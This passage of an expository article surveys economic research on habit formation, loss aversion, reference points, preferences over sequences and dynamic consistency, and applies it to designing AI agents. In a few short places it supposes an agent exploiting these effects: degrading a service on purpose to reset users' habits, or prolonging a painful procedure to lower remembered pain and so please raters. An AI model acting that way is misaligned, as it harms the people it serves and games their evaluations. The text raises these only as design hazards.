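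Zhou estimated that habits fade by about 67% a year, so roughly 90% of a habit reflects the last two years of spending. If a person's spending rises permanently from $5,000 to $7,000 a month, the habit reaches about $6,340 after one year and $6,780 after two. Other people's spending made up about 18% of the habit. About 60% of the gain in satisfaction from higher spending eventually disappeared, which is much closer to the habit strength found in whole economies than to the household average. Answers to hypothetical questions may not match real behaviour, but Ravina (2019), in *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, also found strong habits in the spending of US credit-card holders, with estimates of 0.503 for internal habit and 0.290 for external habit. The low household average is therefore not a reliable guide to how individuals feel.

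### Copying the model into an AI system

Suppose a designer wants an AI system to plan someone's consumption using a habit model, and has to choose between the household estimate of 0.1 and the economy-wide estimate of 0.6. In the three-period example, the choice has a large effect on the plan:

| Plan | Score if θ is really 0.1 | Score if θ is really 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore habit: 4, 4, 4 | 5.79 | 4.53 |
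| Best for 0.1: 3.47, 3.88, 4.66 | 5.81 | 4.73 |
| Best for 0.6: 1.46, 3.07, 7.46 | 5.60 | 5.06 |

If habits are weak, a designer who assumes a habit strength of 0.6 does worse than one who ignores habit, and leaves the person with very little at the start. If habits are strong, ignoring them is the worse mistake. An estimate fitted to a whole economy can also include delays in how households react that are unrelated to satisfaction. The designer would do better to measure the habits of the people the system will serve.

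The formula itself may be wrong too. In $u(c - \theta h)$, raising consumption by θ always offsets one more unit of habit. Zhou tested this formula and a common alternative, which divides consumption by a power of the habit, and the survey answers contradicted both. The fade rate can also matter a great deal. When Zhou put the estimated rate into John Campbell and John Cochrane's widely cited model of share prices, with a realistic discount factor, the model's investors became so cautious that they accepted an interest rate of −92% a year on safe savings.

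More data on people's choices may not settle which preferences an AI system should copy. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) proved that if no particular formula for satisfaction is assumed, any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits people who foresee their habits forming also fits people who enjoy future consumption in advance. But a system should serve these people differently. It might hold back at first for someone who forms habits, and announce good things early to someone who enjoys anticipation.

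Even with the right formula, an agent that foresees habits has a reason to shape them. Suppose it gives a team 12 terabytes of storage over three months, and the team's satisfaction follows the three-period example. The agent needs to remember only last month's allotment, but the best plan gives the team 1.75 terabytes in the first month and leaves the other 10.25 unused that month. Becker and Murphy's consumers can also spend money to shrink their habit stock, and they spend more when it is larger. If the team received 4 terabytes in the first month, the agent would give up as many as 3 of the remaining 8 to erase the habit before the second. It might erase the habit by running the service badly for a while, which is one way an agent could exploit adaptation.

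The designer can remove this incentive by having the agent forecast the habit but ignore its own effect on the habit, as people do with habits set by their neighbours. In this example, doing so lowers the score only slightly, from 5.18 to 5.04.

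## How do reference points and the order of events change what people value?

Habit changes how much satisfaction people get from a given amount of consumption. People also compare what they get with a reference point, such as what they already own or what they expected, and most mind falling short of it more than they enjoy exceeding it. The order of events matters partly because one event can set the reference point from which people judge the next.

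### Gains and losses

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made reference points central to the study of risky choice in 1979, with prospect theory. In their account, people value the possible results of a gamble as gains and losses from a reference point, and total wealth plays no part. The best-known version, from 1992, gives a change of $x$ dollars the value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

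The exponent means that each further dollar matters a little less. A gain of 100 dollars has a value of 57.5, and a gain of 200 has a value of 105.9. The factor λ measures loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 2.25, so a loss of 100 dollars has a value of −129.5. (Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which don't matter for what follows.)

Suppose someone can toss a coin to win 150 dollars or lose 100. The bet gains 25 dollars on average. But if losses count twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2), and ignoring the exponent, its value is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25, so the person turns it down. The habit formula has no kink at the usual level, so a small rise above that level and an equally small cut below it change satisfaction by almost the same amount.

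*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The older figure of 2.25, which many researchers still use, falls outside that range. It came from unpaid choices by 25 graduate students, according to the article's working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021).

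The range is narrow because it describes the average of a large literature. Individual estimates vary much more, and their median was only 1.69. An earlier review reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles and estimated λ at 1.31. Money was the reward in 83% of the studies, and Brown and colleagues left out studies that only compared people's buying and selling prices. A λ of about 2 is therefore a reasonable average for bets on money, but a poor guide to how much worse it is to lose an archive than never to have had one.

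### Which level do people compare with?

Prospect theory needs a reference point but has no rule for finding it. Kahneman and Tversky mostly used the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people compare what they get with what they recently expected. They also kept the ordinary satisfaction from consumption, which prospect theory leaves out:

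$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + \mu\big(m(c) - m(r)\big), \qquad \mu(x) = \begin{cases} \eta x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \eta\lambda x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $m(c)$ is the ordinary value of consuming $c$, and $r$ is the reference level. Each unit of gain adds a further η, and each unit of loss takes away a further ηλ. If there are several goods, people make the comparison separately for each.

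Suppose an employee earns 50,000 dollars this year, $m$ is the salary in thousands, η = 1 and λ = 2. The value of that salary depends heavily on the reference point:

| Reference point | Level | Gain or loss term | Value of earning 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo: last year's salary | 45 | +5 | 55 |
| Expectation: the salary the employee counted on | 60 | −20 | 30 |
| Goal: the salary the employee was aiming for | 55 | −10 | 40 |
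| Recent experience: average of the last few years | 42 | +8 | 58 |

The λ in this formula has to be larger than the one in prospect theory to produce the same behaviour, because a loss also reduces $m$. For a fixed reference point, losing a unit lowers utility by 1 + ηλ and gaining one raises it by 1 + η. With η = 1, the ratio of these reaches 1.955, the average in the literature, only when λ is about 2.9. A designer who used that average as λ in this formula would underestimate people's loss aversion.

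Many experiments can't separate the effects of the status quo from those of expectations, because people who own something usually expect to keep it. Kőszegi and Rabin look for cases where the two differ. Someone who misses a concert they expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, though neither ever owned any part of the concert. Experienced sports card traders, who probably expect to part with what they have just acquired, are much less reluctant to give it up than novices.

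The evidence on goals comes from people who choose their own hours. Some studies of New York taxi drivers found that those who earn a lot early in the day stop sooner, as if they were working towards a daily target. A fixed target would make people work less whenever wages are higher, but stadium vendors are more likely to turn up on days when they can expect to earn more. Both findings make sense if the target is the income the worker expected. An unexpectedly good morning takes a driver past the target, while a holiday when every driver expects good fares raises the target too.

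Expectations depend in turn on what people plan to do. Kőszegi and Rabin require that a person who expects to carry out a plan also wants to carry it out, given that expectation. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 100 dollars to a shopper, again with η = 1 and λ = 2. A shopper who expects to buy will pay up to 150 dollars, because going home without the shoes would feel like a loss. A shopper who expects not to buy will pay at most about 67 dollars, because parting with the money would feel like a loss. At any price in between, the shopper will do whatever they expected to do.

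The requirement can leave someone with a plan they would rather not have. If the shoes will turn out to be free or cost 50 dollars, with equal probability, the only plan the shopper would carry out is to buy them at either price. When λ exceeds 7, paying 50 dollars for something that might have been free hurts so much that the shopper would be better off if the shop were closed. But a plan to stay away would fail, because the shopper would take the shoes if they were free. Few people are that loss-averse, but the example shows how shifting reference points can keep someone from following the plan they would prefer. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) applies the same requirement to plans over several periods, with people who also react to news about their future consumption.

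An average of past salaries is easy to add to a state description, because it works like a habit stock. An expectation can't be calculated from a record of events in the same way, and it may cover several possible results. Kőszegi and Rabin compare the actual result with each of them, weighted by its probability. For example, a person might face an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars, where each dollar above a possible result adds 1 to the value (η = 1) and each dollar below it subtracts 2 (λ = 2). The average is 50, comparing 100 with the possible 0 adds 25, and comparing 0 with the possible 100 subtracts 50, which leaves 25. A sure 26 dollars is therefore better. The ranking reverses if a coin toss first decides whether the person gets 100 dollars outright or the option they chose. The value is then 56.25 with the gamble and 44.50 with the sure sum.

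People have reversed their preference between two options when both were mixed with the same third possibility, which violates expected utility. No utility function on trajectories can reproduce these preferences if a trajectory lists only states and actions, because the same events feel different to someone who expected something else. The state would also have to include the person's expectations.

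### People who weigh gains more than losses

An average λ of nearly 2 can include people who are not loss-averse. Someone with a λ below 1 is gain-seeking, meaning a gain matters more to them than an equal loss. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, measured each person's λ and then tested whether expectations affected that person as the model predicts.

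In the first experiment, 500 people in San Diego said how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. If people compare each possible result with the others they expected, the uncertain rate motivates them as much as a fixed rate of

$$\bar w - 0.25\,(\lambda - 1)\,\Delta w$$

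where $\bar w$ is the average rate and $\Delta w$ the gap between the two. That comes to 15 cents for someone with λ = 2 and 22.5 cents for someone with λ = 0.5. A person who offers to do less work at the uncertain rate is therefore loss-averse, and one who offers to do more is gain-seeking.

The second stage changed only what people could expect. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would get either 20 dollars or nothing, however much they had done. In the low condition, the chance of the 20 dollars was 5% and the chance of nothing was 45%, and in the high condition these were swapped. Neither amount depends on effort, so ordinary economic theory predicts no difference. In the expectations model, the prospect of 20 dollars makes low earnings feel like a loss, and another row of text reduces that loss:

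| Value of one more row | λ = 2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low condition | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| High condition | 14 cents | 8 cents |

Among the people whose loss aversion (λ) Campos-Mercade and colleagues could estimate, about 71% were loss-averse and 29% were gain-seeking. People offered to do roughly 26% more work in the high condition, and the effect was larger among the more loss-averse. Gain-seekers also offered slightly more work in that condition, but the model predicts they would offer less. The individual estimates were also noisy, and half were too close to neutral to classify with confidence.

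In the second experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn each received one of two objects and said which they preferred. A strong preference for the object they had been given indicated loss aversion. They then received one object from a different pair, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and could swap it for the other. In one condition, a random draw would force the swap half the time, even if they chose to keep their object. Loss-averse people should then be more willing to swap, because choosing to swap makes the result certain.

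On average, the forced swaps had no effect, and about 38% of people chose to swap in both conditions. But forced swaps made strongly loss-averse people more willing to exchange and gain-seekers less willing. Campos-Mercade and colleagues argue that this may explain why earlier tests of the expectations model disagreed, since most of them assumed that everyone was loss-averse. The model still didn't fit exactly, because the effect changed sign at a λ of about 1.5 instead of the predicted 1. Expectations evidently matter, but the status quo or limited attention may matter too.

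A person's λ also seems to vary from one kind of choice to another. In San Diego, people's λ in money lotteries had a correlation of only 0.09 with their λ at work, and the lottery λ did not predict their response to the high condition. A system that learns how much someone dislikes losing a bet therefore learns little about how they feel about other losses. The proportions may also differ in other populations. Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested people from university laboratories, and they cite research that found up to 59% gain-seeking behaviour in the general population.

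### Saving the best for last

A separable objective with a discount factor below 1 favors putting the best event first and the worst last. A person with this objective would choose a falling salary over a rising one with the same total. Most people say they prefer the rising salary. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) cites a study in which 83% preferred a salary that rose from 23,000 to 27,000 dollars over five years to one that fell from 27,000 to 23,000.

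Reference points can account for this. If the employee compares each salary with the previous year's, with η = 1 and λ = 2, gains add 4 to the value of the rising path and losses subtract 8 from the value of the falling path. It could also be that people enjoy looking forward to good things and want to get bad things over with, or that they give extra weight to the end of a sequence because they imagine looking back on it.

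Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, showed that whether people want a better outcome sooner or later can depend on whether they see it alone or as part of a sequence. They asked 95 Harvard students to choose between free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one, and 82 preferred the French. Of these, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. When they chose the order in which to have both dinners, 57% put the French one last.

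At least 37% of them must have given both answers, and no separable objective fits both. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights on the first and second month, and $F$ and $G$ the values of the French and Greek dinners. Wanting the French dinner sooner means that $w_1 > w_2$. Wanting it last in the pair means that

$$w_1 G + w_2 F > w_1 F + w_2 G$$

which, since $F > G$, requires $w_2 > w_1$. The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so the new question added almost nothing to the choice except a reminder that it was between two sequences.

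The spacing between events also affects the order people prefer. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and another with friends. When the visits were this weekend and next, 90% put the aunt first. When the second visit was six months later, only 52% did. When both visits were about six months away and a week apart, 83% did. People seem to see events close together as a sequence that ought to improve, and events far apart more as separate choices. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that people might want to get the aunt's visit over with even if it were the only one, so the 90% is weak evidence that they prefer sequences that improve. The drop to 52% is harder to explain by that wish, because putting off the aunt for six months also means dreading the visit for longer.

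People even spread out their plans more when they had a deadline. The museum's visitors were scheduling two free restaurant dinners. Those without a deadline planned to have the second dinner within a median of 8 weeks, compared with 26 weeks for those who had to use both within two years. A deadline only removes options, so it gave nobody a reason to wait longer, but visitors seem to have treated it as suggesting a period over which to spread the dinners.

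### An even spread as the reference point

In another question, about five weekends, 88% of people preferred a French dinner on the third weekend to one on the first, with the other evenings at home. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, 51% preferred the French dinner on the first weekend. Under a separable objective, the lobster dinner could not have affected the choice, because it was the same in both options.

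Habit formation can't explain the change either. Eating the French dinner on the third weekend instead of the first leaves a stronger habit on the fifth. If satisfaction grows more slowly as meals get better, that habit reduces enjoyment of an evening at home more than enjoyment of a lobster dinner. Adding the lobster should therefore have made people more willing to wait for the French dinner, but it made them less willing.

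Loewenstein and Prelec explain the result with a reference point for the sequence as a whole, which is the same total satisfaction spread evenly over time. Let $u_t$ be the satisfaction in period $t$ and $\bar u$ the average over the sequence. The gap between the even pace and the actual total so far is

$$d_t = t\,\bar u - (u_1 + \cdots + u_t)$$

and the value of the sequence is

$$V = \sum_t u_t + \beta \sum_t d_t + \sigma \sum_t |d_t|$$

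A positive $d_t$ means that, on average, the remaining periods are better than those already past. People who like improvement have a positive β, and people who like an even spread have a negative σ. Score an evening at home as 0, the French dinner as 1 and the lobster as 2, and let β = 0.2 and σ = −0.3. In a three-weekend version of the problem, the values are:

| Sequence | Sum of $u_t$ | Sum of $d_t$ | Sum of $\lvert d_t\rvert$ | Value |
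|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Home, French, home | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Home, French, lobster | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |

It is better to wait for the French dinner only if there is no lobster. For a person with these values of β and σ, each unit ahead of the even pace lowers the sequence's value by 0.5, and each unit behind lowers it by 0.1. This is a kind of loss aversion about the shape of the whole sequence, since using up the good things early hurts more than saving them.

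An agent with this objective would need more memory than one with a habit stock. The even pace depends on the average of the entire sequence, so the agent can't calculate the early gaps until the sequence ends. Its state therefore generally has to include the running total at every earlier step as well as the current one.

### Remembered pain and plain money

In studies published from 1993 onward, Kahneman and several colleagues found that people looking back on a painful episode judge it mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. This pattern is called the peak-end rule. Frederick and Loewenstein cite these studies among the evidence that people remember improving sequences more favourably than flat or declining ones.

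Suppose a patient's pain is 4, 8 and 7 in the first three minutes of a procedure, and that the remembered pain is the average of the peak and the end, which is 7.5. Two more minutes at 3 raise the total from 19 to 25 but lower the remembered pain to 5.5. This averaging rule is easy to write as a trajectory objective, because the state needs only one extra number, for the worst pain so far. But an agent that minimised remembered pain would prolong the procedure, and the patient would suffer more. People who rate an AI agent's finished work in training may also judge it from memory, with similar results.

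Plain money is an exception to the preference for improvement. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 181 Princeton students to compare two laboratories that would pay them to take part in a study. One would pay 2,000 dollars now and 1,000 in a year. The other would pay 1,000 now, and the students named the payment in a year that would make the two offers equally good. Anyone who preferred a rising sequence should have named less than 2,000 dollars, but only 4 students did, and the average was 2,711. Asking for more than 2,000 makes financial sense, because money that arrives early can earn interest. The same argument applies to wages, but people may read a falling salary as a sign of what will happen after the last year shown. The wage study also offered people a choice, while this one asked them for an amount.

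People can report different preferences about the timing of events depending on how they are asked. When Frederick and Loewenstein repeated the choice between French and Greek dinners, 51% of people preferred to have the better dinner last, but only 37% of a second group would pay more for that order. They also described a study in which people ate three ounces of ketchup. When asked when they would rather eat it, 81% chose the same day, but among those who instead named a price for each date, only 14% asked for less money to eat it that day than later. Another group distributed 30 massages and 30 headaches over eight years, and the most common pattern for both was roughly even.

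Choosing between two sequences draws people's attention to whether they rise or fall, while putting a price on a sequence draws attention to the drawbacks of delay. Frederick and Loewenstein doubt that the contrasts people imagine when comparing sequences always affect how they experience the events later. In one experiment they cite, people who ate two jellybeans in a row expected the first to change how much they enjoyed the second, but it didn't.

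So how people value a sequence depends on whether it is presented to them as a sequence and on what they are asked to do with it. In a further test, 140 students said which order of the two dinners they preferred and which they would pay more for. Almost all gave the same answer to both questions, and about two thirds of them favoured having the French dinner first. But 76% of the students who saw the payment question first would pay more to have the French dinner first, compared with 56% of those who saw the preference question first.

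## Does valuing histories make a decision-maker abandon its plans?

Discounting can make people abandon a plan even when their habits and reference points stay fixed, as in the earlier choice between 100 and 110 dollars. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when this happens.

### A plan that a later self rejects

Strotz considers someone who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time. In discrete periods, the value of a plan at date τ is

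$$U_\tau = \sum_t \lambda(t-\tau)\,u_t(c_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the satisfaction from consumption at date $t$, and the weight λ depends on how far away that date is. Strotz separates this weight from the importance of the date itself. Someone may value champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason is as strong in March as in August. If they also care less about the champagne because it is far off, they will give it more weight as the day approaches.

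Suppose a person has 12 units to consume over three periods, and satisfaction in each period is the square root of consumption in that period, with no habit. The person gives the current period a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of β. A β below 1 is called present bias. The table uses β = ½, a strong bias chosen to give round numbers.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Value as judged in period 1 |
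|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made in period 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.24 |
| What the person does after replanning | 8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.17 |
| Best the person can do by foreseeing the change | 8.28 | 2.98 | 0.74 | 4.17 |

In period 1, the person gives periods 2 and 3 the same weight and plans to consume 2 units in each. When period 2 arrives, the person gives it twice the weight of period 3 and consumes 3.2 units instead. With a milder bias of β = 0.9, the person would still break the plan, but by less, consuming 4.10 units in period 2 instead of the planned 3.71.

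Strotz proved that a plan of this kind always survives replanning only if the weight shrinks by the same factor with each period of delay, so that $\lambda(t) = k^t$. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957. (A sum of goals with different discount factors does not shrink at a constant rate, so it can cause the same trouble.)

People who know they will stray from their plans have two remedies. One is to restrict their later choices, which Strotz calls precommitment. He chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money earlier. The other remedy is to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. In the example, this foresight adds almost nothing to the value, while enforcing the original plan would raise it from 4.17 to 4.24. Strotz thought people would precommit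 more often if they were more certain of their future tastes and opportunities.

Towards the end of the article, Strotz lets satisfaction at each date depend in any way on earlier and later consumption. A constant discount rate is still enough to keep plans consistent, as long as the formula for satisfaction does not change with the date of planning.

The earlier habit example confirms this. With a habit strength of ½ and no discounting, the best way to consume 12 units was about 1.75, 3.26 and 6.99. If the person replans after the first period, with 10.25 units left and a habit based on the 1.75 already consumed, the best continuation is still 3.26 and 6.99. First-period consumption affects what the person wants in the second period, but they already accounted for that when they made the original plan.

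### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of changing plans often run together three properties of an agent's preferences:

- **The same ranking at every date.** The agent ranks complete, dated courses of events in the same order whenever it considers them.
- **A ranking that depends only on delay.** The agent applies the same rule every day, and the rule refers to how far away events are, never to the calendar.
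- **Dynamic consistency.** When the time comes, the agent still prefers the action its plan prescribed.

Someone with present bias can fully satisfy the second property. They may apply the same rule to the 100 and 110 dollars every day of the year, which is why they change their mind about any particular pair of payments as the dates approach.

Now suppose the weights of 1, ½ and ½ belong to the three periods themselves, perhaps because a festival falls in the first. This person also plans to consume 8, 2 and 2 units. When the second period arrives, its weight is still ½, so they consume 2 units as planned.

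| | Same ranking at every date | Depends only on delay | Dynamically consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discount factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present bias | No | Yes | No |
| Weights tied to calendar dates | Yes | No | Yes |
| On Wednesday, reverses the order of two options it had already rejected | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows that dynamic consistency is a weaker requirement than keeping the same ranking of options. An agent can change how it ranks options it was never going to take without abandoning its plan.

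### Why a fixed ranking of trajectories keeps plans intact

Let $U$ be a utility function on complete trajectories, and let π be the plan with the highest expected utility at the start. The agent follows π and reaches a history $h$ that had probability $P(h)$ under the plan. Suppose it now finds a continuation $\sigma'$ that it prefers to the planned one, σ. At the start, it could have chosen a plan identical to π except for a switch to $\sigma'$ after $h$. The advantage of that plan would have been

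$$P(h)\,\big(E[U \mid h, \sigma'] - E[U \mid h, \sigma]\big) > 0$$

But $\pi$ was already the best plan, so no such $\sigma'$ can exist. The argument holds however $U$ uses the past, so it covers habits, promises and the rule about writing to colleagues after deleting an archive. It also holds when the agent learns something new, because a plan specifies what to do after each thing the agent might learn. For example, if the agent planned to wait whenever a colleague's job was running, then it is following its plan when it sees a job running and waits.

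The agent must still update its probabilities correctly. Siniscalchi (2011) states the standard result that a person who updates by Bayes' rule and whose risk attitudes don't change is dynamically consistent. Even if it updates correctly, an agent with this kind of objective can abandon its plans in three ways.

A decision-maker that values histories can abandon its plan if it forgets what has happened. In the habit example, an agent that loses its record of the first period and assumes there is no habit will choose 2.73 and 7.52 units for the remaining periods instead of 3.26 and 6.99. A software agent that restarts without its log could make the same mistake.

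It can also reset its reference point. Suppose someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains has to toss a coin for 100 dollars. If they lose, they may take a second bet, with an even chance of winning 120 dollars or losing 100. Measured from their original wealth, stopping after a loss has a value of −200. Taking the second bet leaves them either 20 dollars up or 200 down, with an average value of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 400 = −190. So they plan to take it. If they start counting afresh after the first loss, stopping is worth 0 and the bet is worth 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 200 = −40, so they refuse. Keeping a record of the first toss is no help if the person no longer measures from the same point. (Reference points based on expectations are harder to hold fixed, because they depend on the plan itself.)

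The third way is to acquire a new ranking. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes an example that the economist Peter Hammond gave in 1976. A person would most like to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop. Never starting comes second, and addiction comes last. But once the person has started, they prefer to continue. A myopic person, who does whatever looks best at each moment, starts the drug and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees the change and never starts. The preferences would still reverse even if the state included a perfect record of every dose.

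An agent that values the past is therefore no more likely to abandon its plans than one that values only final states, as long as it keeps its records, its reference point and its ranking. But it has more to keep, since an agent scored only on the final state of a disk can lose its log and still finish the job correctly.

### Should risks that someone has escaped still count?

The argument above assumes that the agent averages utility over trajectories. Many people's choices between gambles do not fit any such average. Offered 8 pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 14 pounds, a person may take the 8. But if both chances are divided by four, to give a 25% chance of 8 pounds or a 20% chance of 14, the same person may prefer the 14. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the first choice means that $u(8) > 0.8\,u(14)$. Multiplying both sides by ¼ gives $0.25\,u(8) > 0.2\,u(14)$, which contradicts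 the second choice. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

The pattern causes trouble when the same gamble happens in two stages. Suppose the person must first win a draw with a one in four chance of success, and then chooses between 8 pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 14 pounds. Before the draw, they prefer to plan on taking the gamble, but once they have won the draw, they face the original choice and want the 8 pounds.

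Hammond holds that the preferences are at fault. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) requires that a person's behaviour in every possible decision tree depend only on the possible consequences, and that it be the same in the later part of a tree as it would be if that part stood alone. Anyone who meets these requirements and a continuity condition must maximise expected utility. The practical case for this view is that people usually can change their minds. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) argues that people who follow rivals to expected utility risk revising their plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

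Hammond still allows history to matter, since in the 1992 paper the consequence at the end of each path can summarise everything ethically relevant that happened along it. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, follows Hammond in holding that consequences should include whatever the decision-maker cares about, and extends this to things that never happened. For example, someone leaving an argument may want to slam the door only if their friend would have shouted at them had they stayed. The consequence can then include the shouting, even though it never happened. This flexibility has the same drawback as state augmentation, because if the description may include anything, the rule that only consequences matter excludes very little.

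In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina (1989) defends people who violate expected utility. He argues that a risk someone has already borne can still matter to them, much as a meal they have eaten does. After surviving the draw, such a person still counts the danger they escaped, so they treat the options as a 25% chance of 8 pounds and a 20% chance of 14, and take the gamble as planned.

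Machina's best example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. One child wins the toss, and the other argues that she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving the treat away directly. If only what can still happen mattered, the child would be right, and the mother would have the same reason to toss again after every toss. Most people think she should hand over the treat, because both children have had their chance.

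Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why a second toss would be wrong. If the mother tosses again only when the first child wins, that child's overall chance of the treat falls to one quarter and the other's rises to three quarters. The fair chance benefited both children, and it lasts only if she keeps to the result. They add that she can satisfy Hammond's rule in form by counting the chances she gave each child as part of the consequence, though this doesn't change her behaviour.

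Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend this defence to every past risk. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown mixture. Someone who likes to know the odds may bet on red, because its chance is exactly one third. If they then learn that the ball is not green, the chance of red could be anything from one third to certainty. They no longer have their original reason for choosing red, and unlike the mother, they have no promise of fairness to protect. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that this person should respond to the news.

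In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen offers another way to keep a plan, which is to be resolute. A resolute person adopts the plan that looks best at the start and treats that judgement as settling what to do later. As Lotito describes it, such a person may carry out a step even if, on reaching it, they would otherwise prefer not to. A resolute person could use the drug while it is harmless and then stop.

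| | The addictive drug | The two-stage gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to stop, but becomes an addict | Plans to gamble, but takes the 8 pounds |
| Sophisticated | Never starts | Foresees taking the 8 pounds, and does |
| Resolute | Stops in time | Gambles as planned |

Judged from the start, the resolute person does best in both cases and doesn't have to pay anyone to enforce the plan. But it is hard to explain how the resolve works. Someone who can simply decide not to act on a craving is hardly an addict, and relying on resolve is dangerous for anyone who can't. Most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication, according to Bradley and Stefánsson, who argue that a sophisticated person can keep a commitment when the past gives them a reason to.

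Much of the dispute disappears when the objective is defined over trajectories. If each complete trajectory counts as a consequence and the agent maximises expected utility, the agent satisfies Hammond's conditions and carries out its plans. The dispute remains when risks that didn't materialise still matter, as they did for the two nighttime deletions, because a trajectory of states and actions doesn't include them. Machina's approach would require the agent to remember the odds it faced as well as what happened.

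### Do people treat bygones as bygones?

Most of this dispute concerns how people ought to choose, but Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested whether risks people have already escaped affect their actual choices. They recruited 377 people at the University of Nottingham, mostly students, and gave each of them one real-money choice between the options above, 8 pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 14 pounds.

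One group made the choice straight away. The others first had to survive a draw from eight squares on a screen, and anyone who picked a losing square got nothing from the task. In one version, they picked a single square and six of the eight were losers. In the other, they picked six squares, one after another, and only one was a loser. The chance of surviving was one in four in both versions, but surviving six picks should feel luckier.

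| Earlier risk | People who started | People who reached the choice | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 56% |
| One pick | 162 | 50 | 48% |
| Six picks | 167 | 46 | 52% |

Machina's account predicts more gambling after an earlier risk, at least among people who show the common ratio effect. Research on mood suggests the opposite, because people who feel lucky may not want to take another risk. Cubitt and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. When they asked the 144 people who had reached the choice to explain it, only 4 referred to the past, including one who wrote, "I don't believe I'm lucky enough to get it right twice".

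The result is informative because these people departed from expected utility maximisation, which predicts no difference. In hypothetical questions afterwards, about 53% chose the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and about 88% did when both chances were much smaller, which is a strong common ratio effect. If people had fully carried the earlier risk into their choice, gambling should have risen by about the same 35 points. The groups are too small to rule out a rise of about 10 points, but a rise of 35 would have been hard to miss.

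The earlier risk in this experiment was also a limited form of history. It lasted a few minutes and left people with no habit, promise or possession, so the result does not conflict with the evidence that past consumption affects satisfaction. Cubitt and colleagues did not ask people to commit to a plan before the draw, so they could not observe anyone abandoning one.

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) did compare choices before and after new information, using a version of the urn with three colours. Most people who were indifferent to unknown odds followed both principles: they kept their plans and ignored what could no longer happen. Most people who disliked unknown odds violated at least one principle, and they were more likely to ignore what could no longer happen than to keep their plans. In both experiments, people whose preferences put the two principles in conflict tended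 to follow Hammond's view of the past, though they lacked the expected-utility preferences that would make it safe.

Evidence from the game show *Deal or No Deal* seems to point the other way. Contestants gradually eliminate prizes while a "banker" repeatedly offers them a guaranteed sum to stop. In 2008, Thierry Post and colleagues analysed the show and found that contestants' willingness to take risks varied with their earlier luck. They explained this with a reference point that adjusts slowly, so that contestants partly judge an offer by what they hoped for at the start.

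These data cannot isolate the effect of the past. As Cubitt and colleagues point out, lucky and unlucky contestants have different prizes left and receive different offers, so researchers need a statistical model to separate the effect of luck from the effect of the stakes. No contestant faces the same decision without the history. The producers may also choose contestants who react dramatically, and the host and audience may influence them. On the other hand, the prizes are far larger than 14 pounds, and a reference point that adjusts slowly may matter more when people have spent a whole game imagining a fortune.

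If contestants do adjust their reference points this way, they will sometimes abandon their plans. In the earlier example with the two coin tosses, the person planned to take the second bet after losing 100 dollars. They will keep to that plan only if their reference point has fallen by less than 20 dollars by the time they face the second bet.

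## Can one agent serve goals with different time horizons without contradicting itself?

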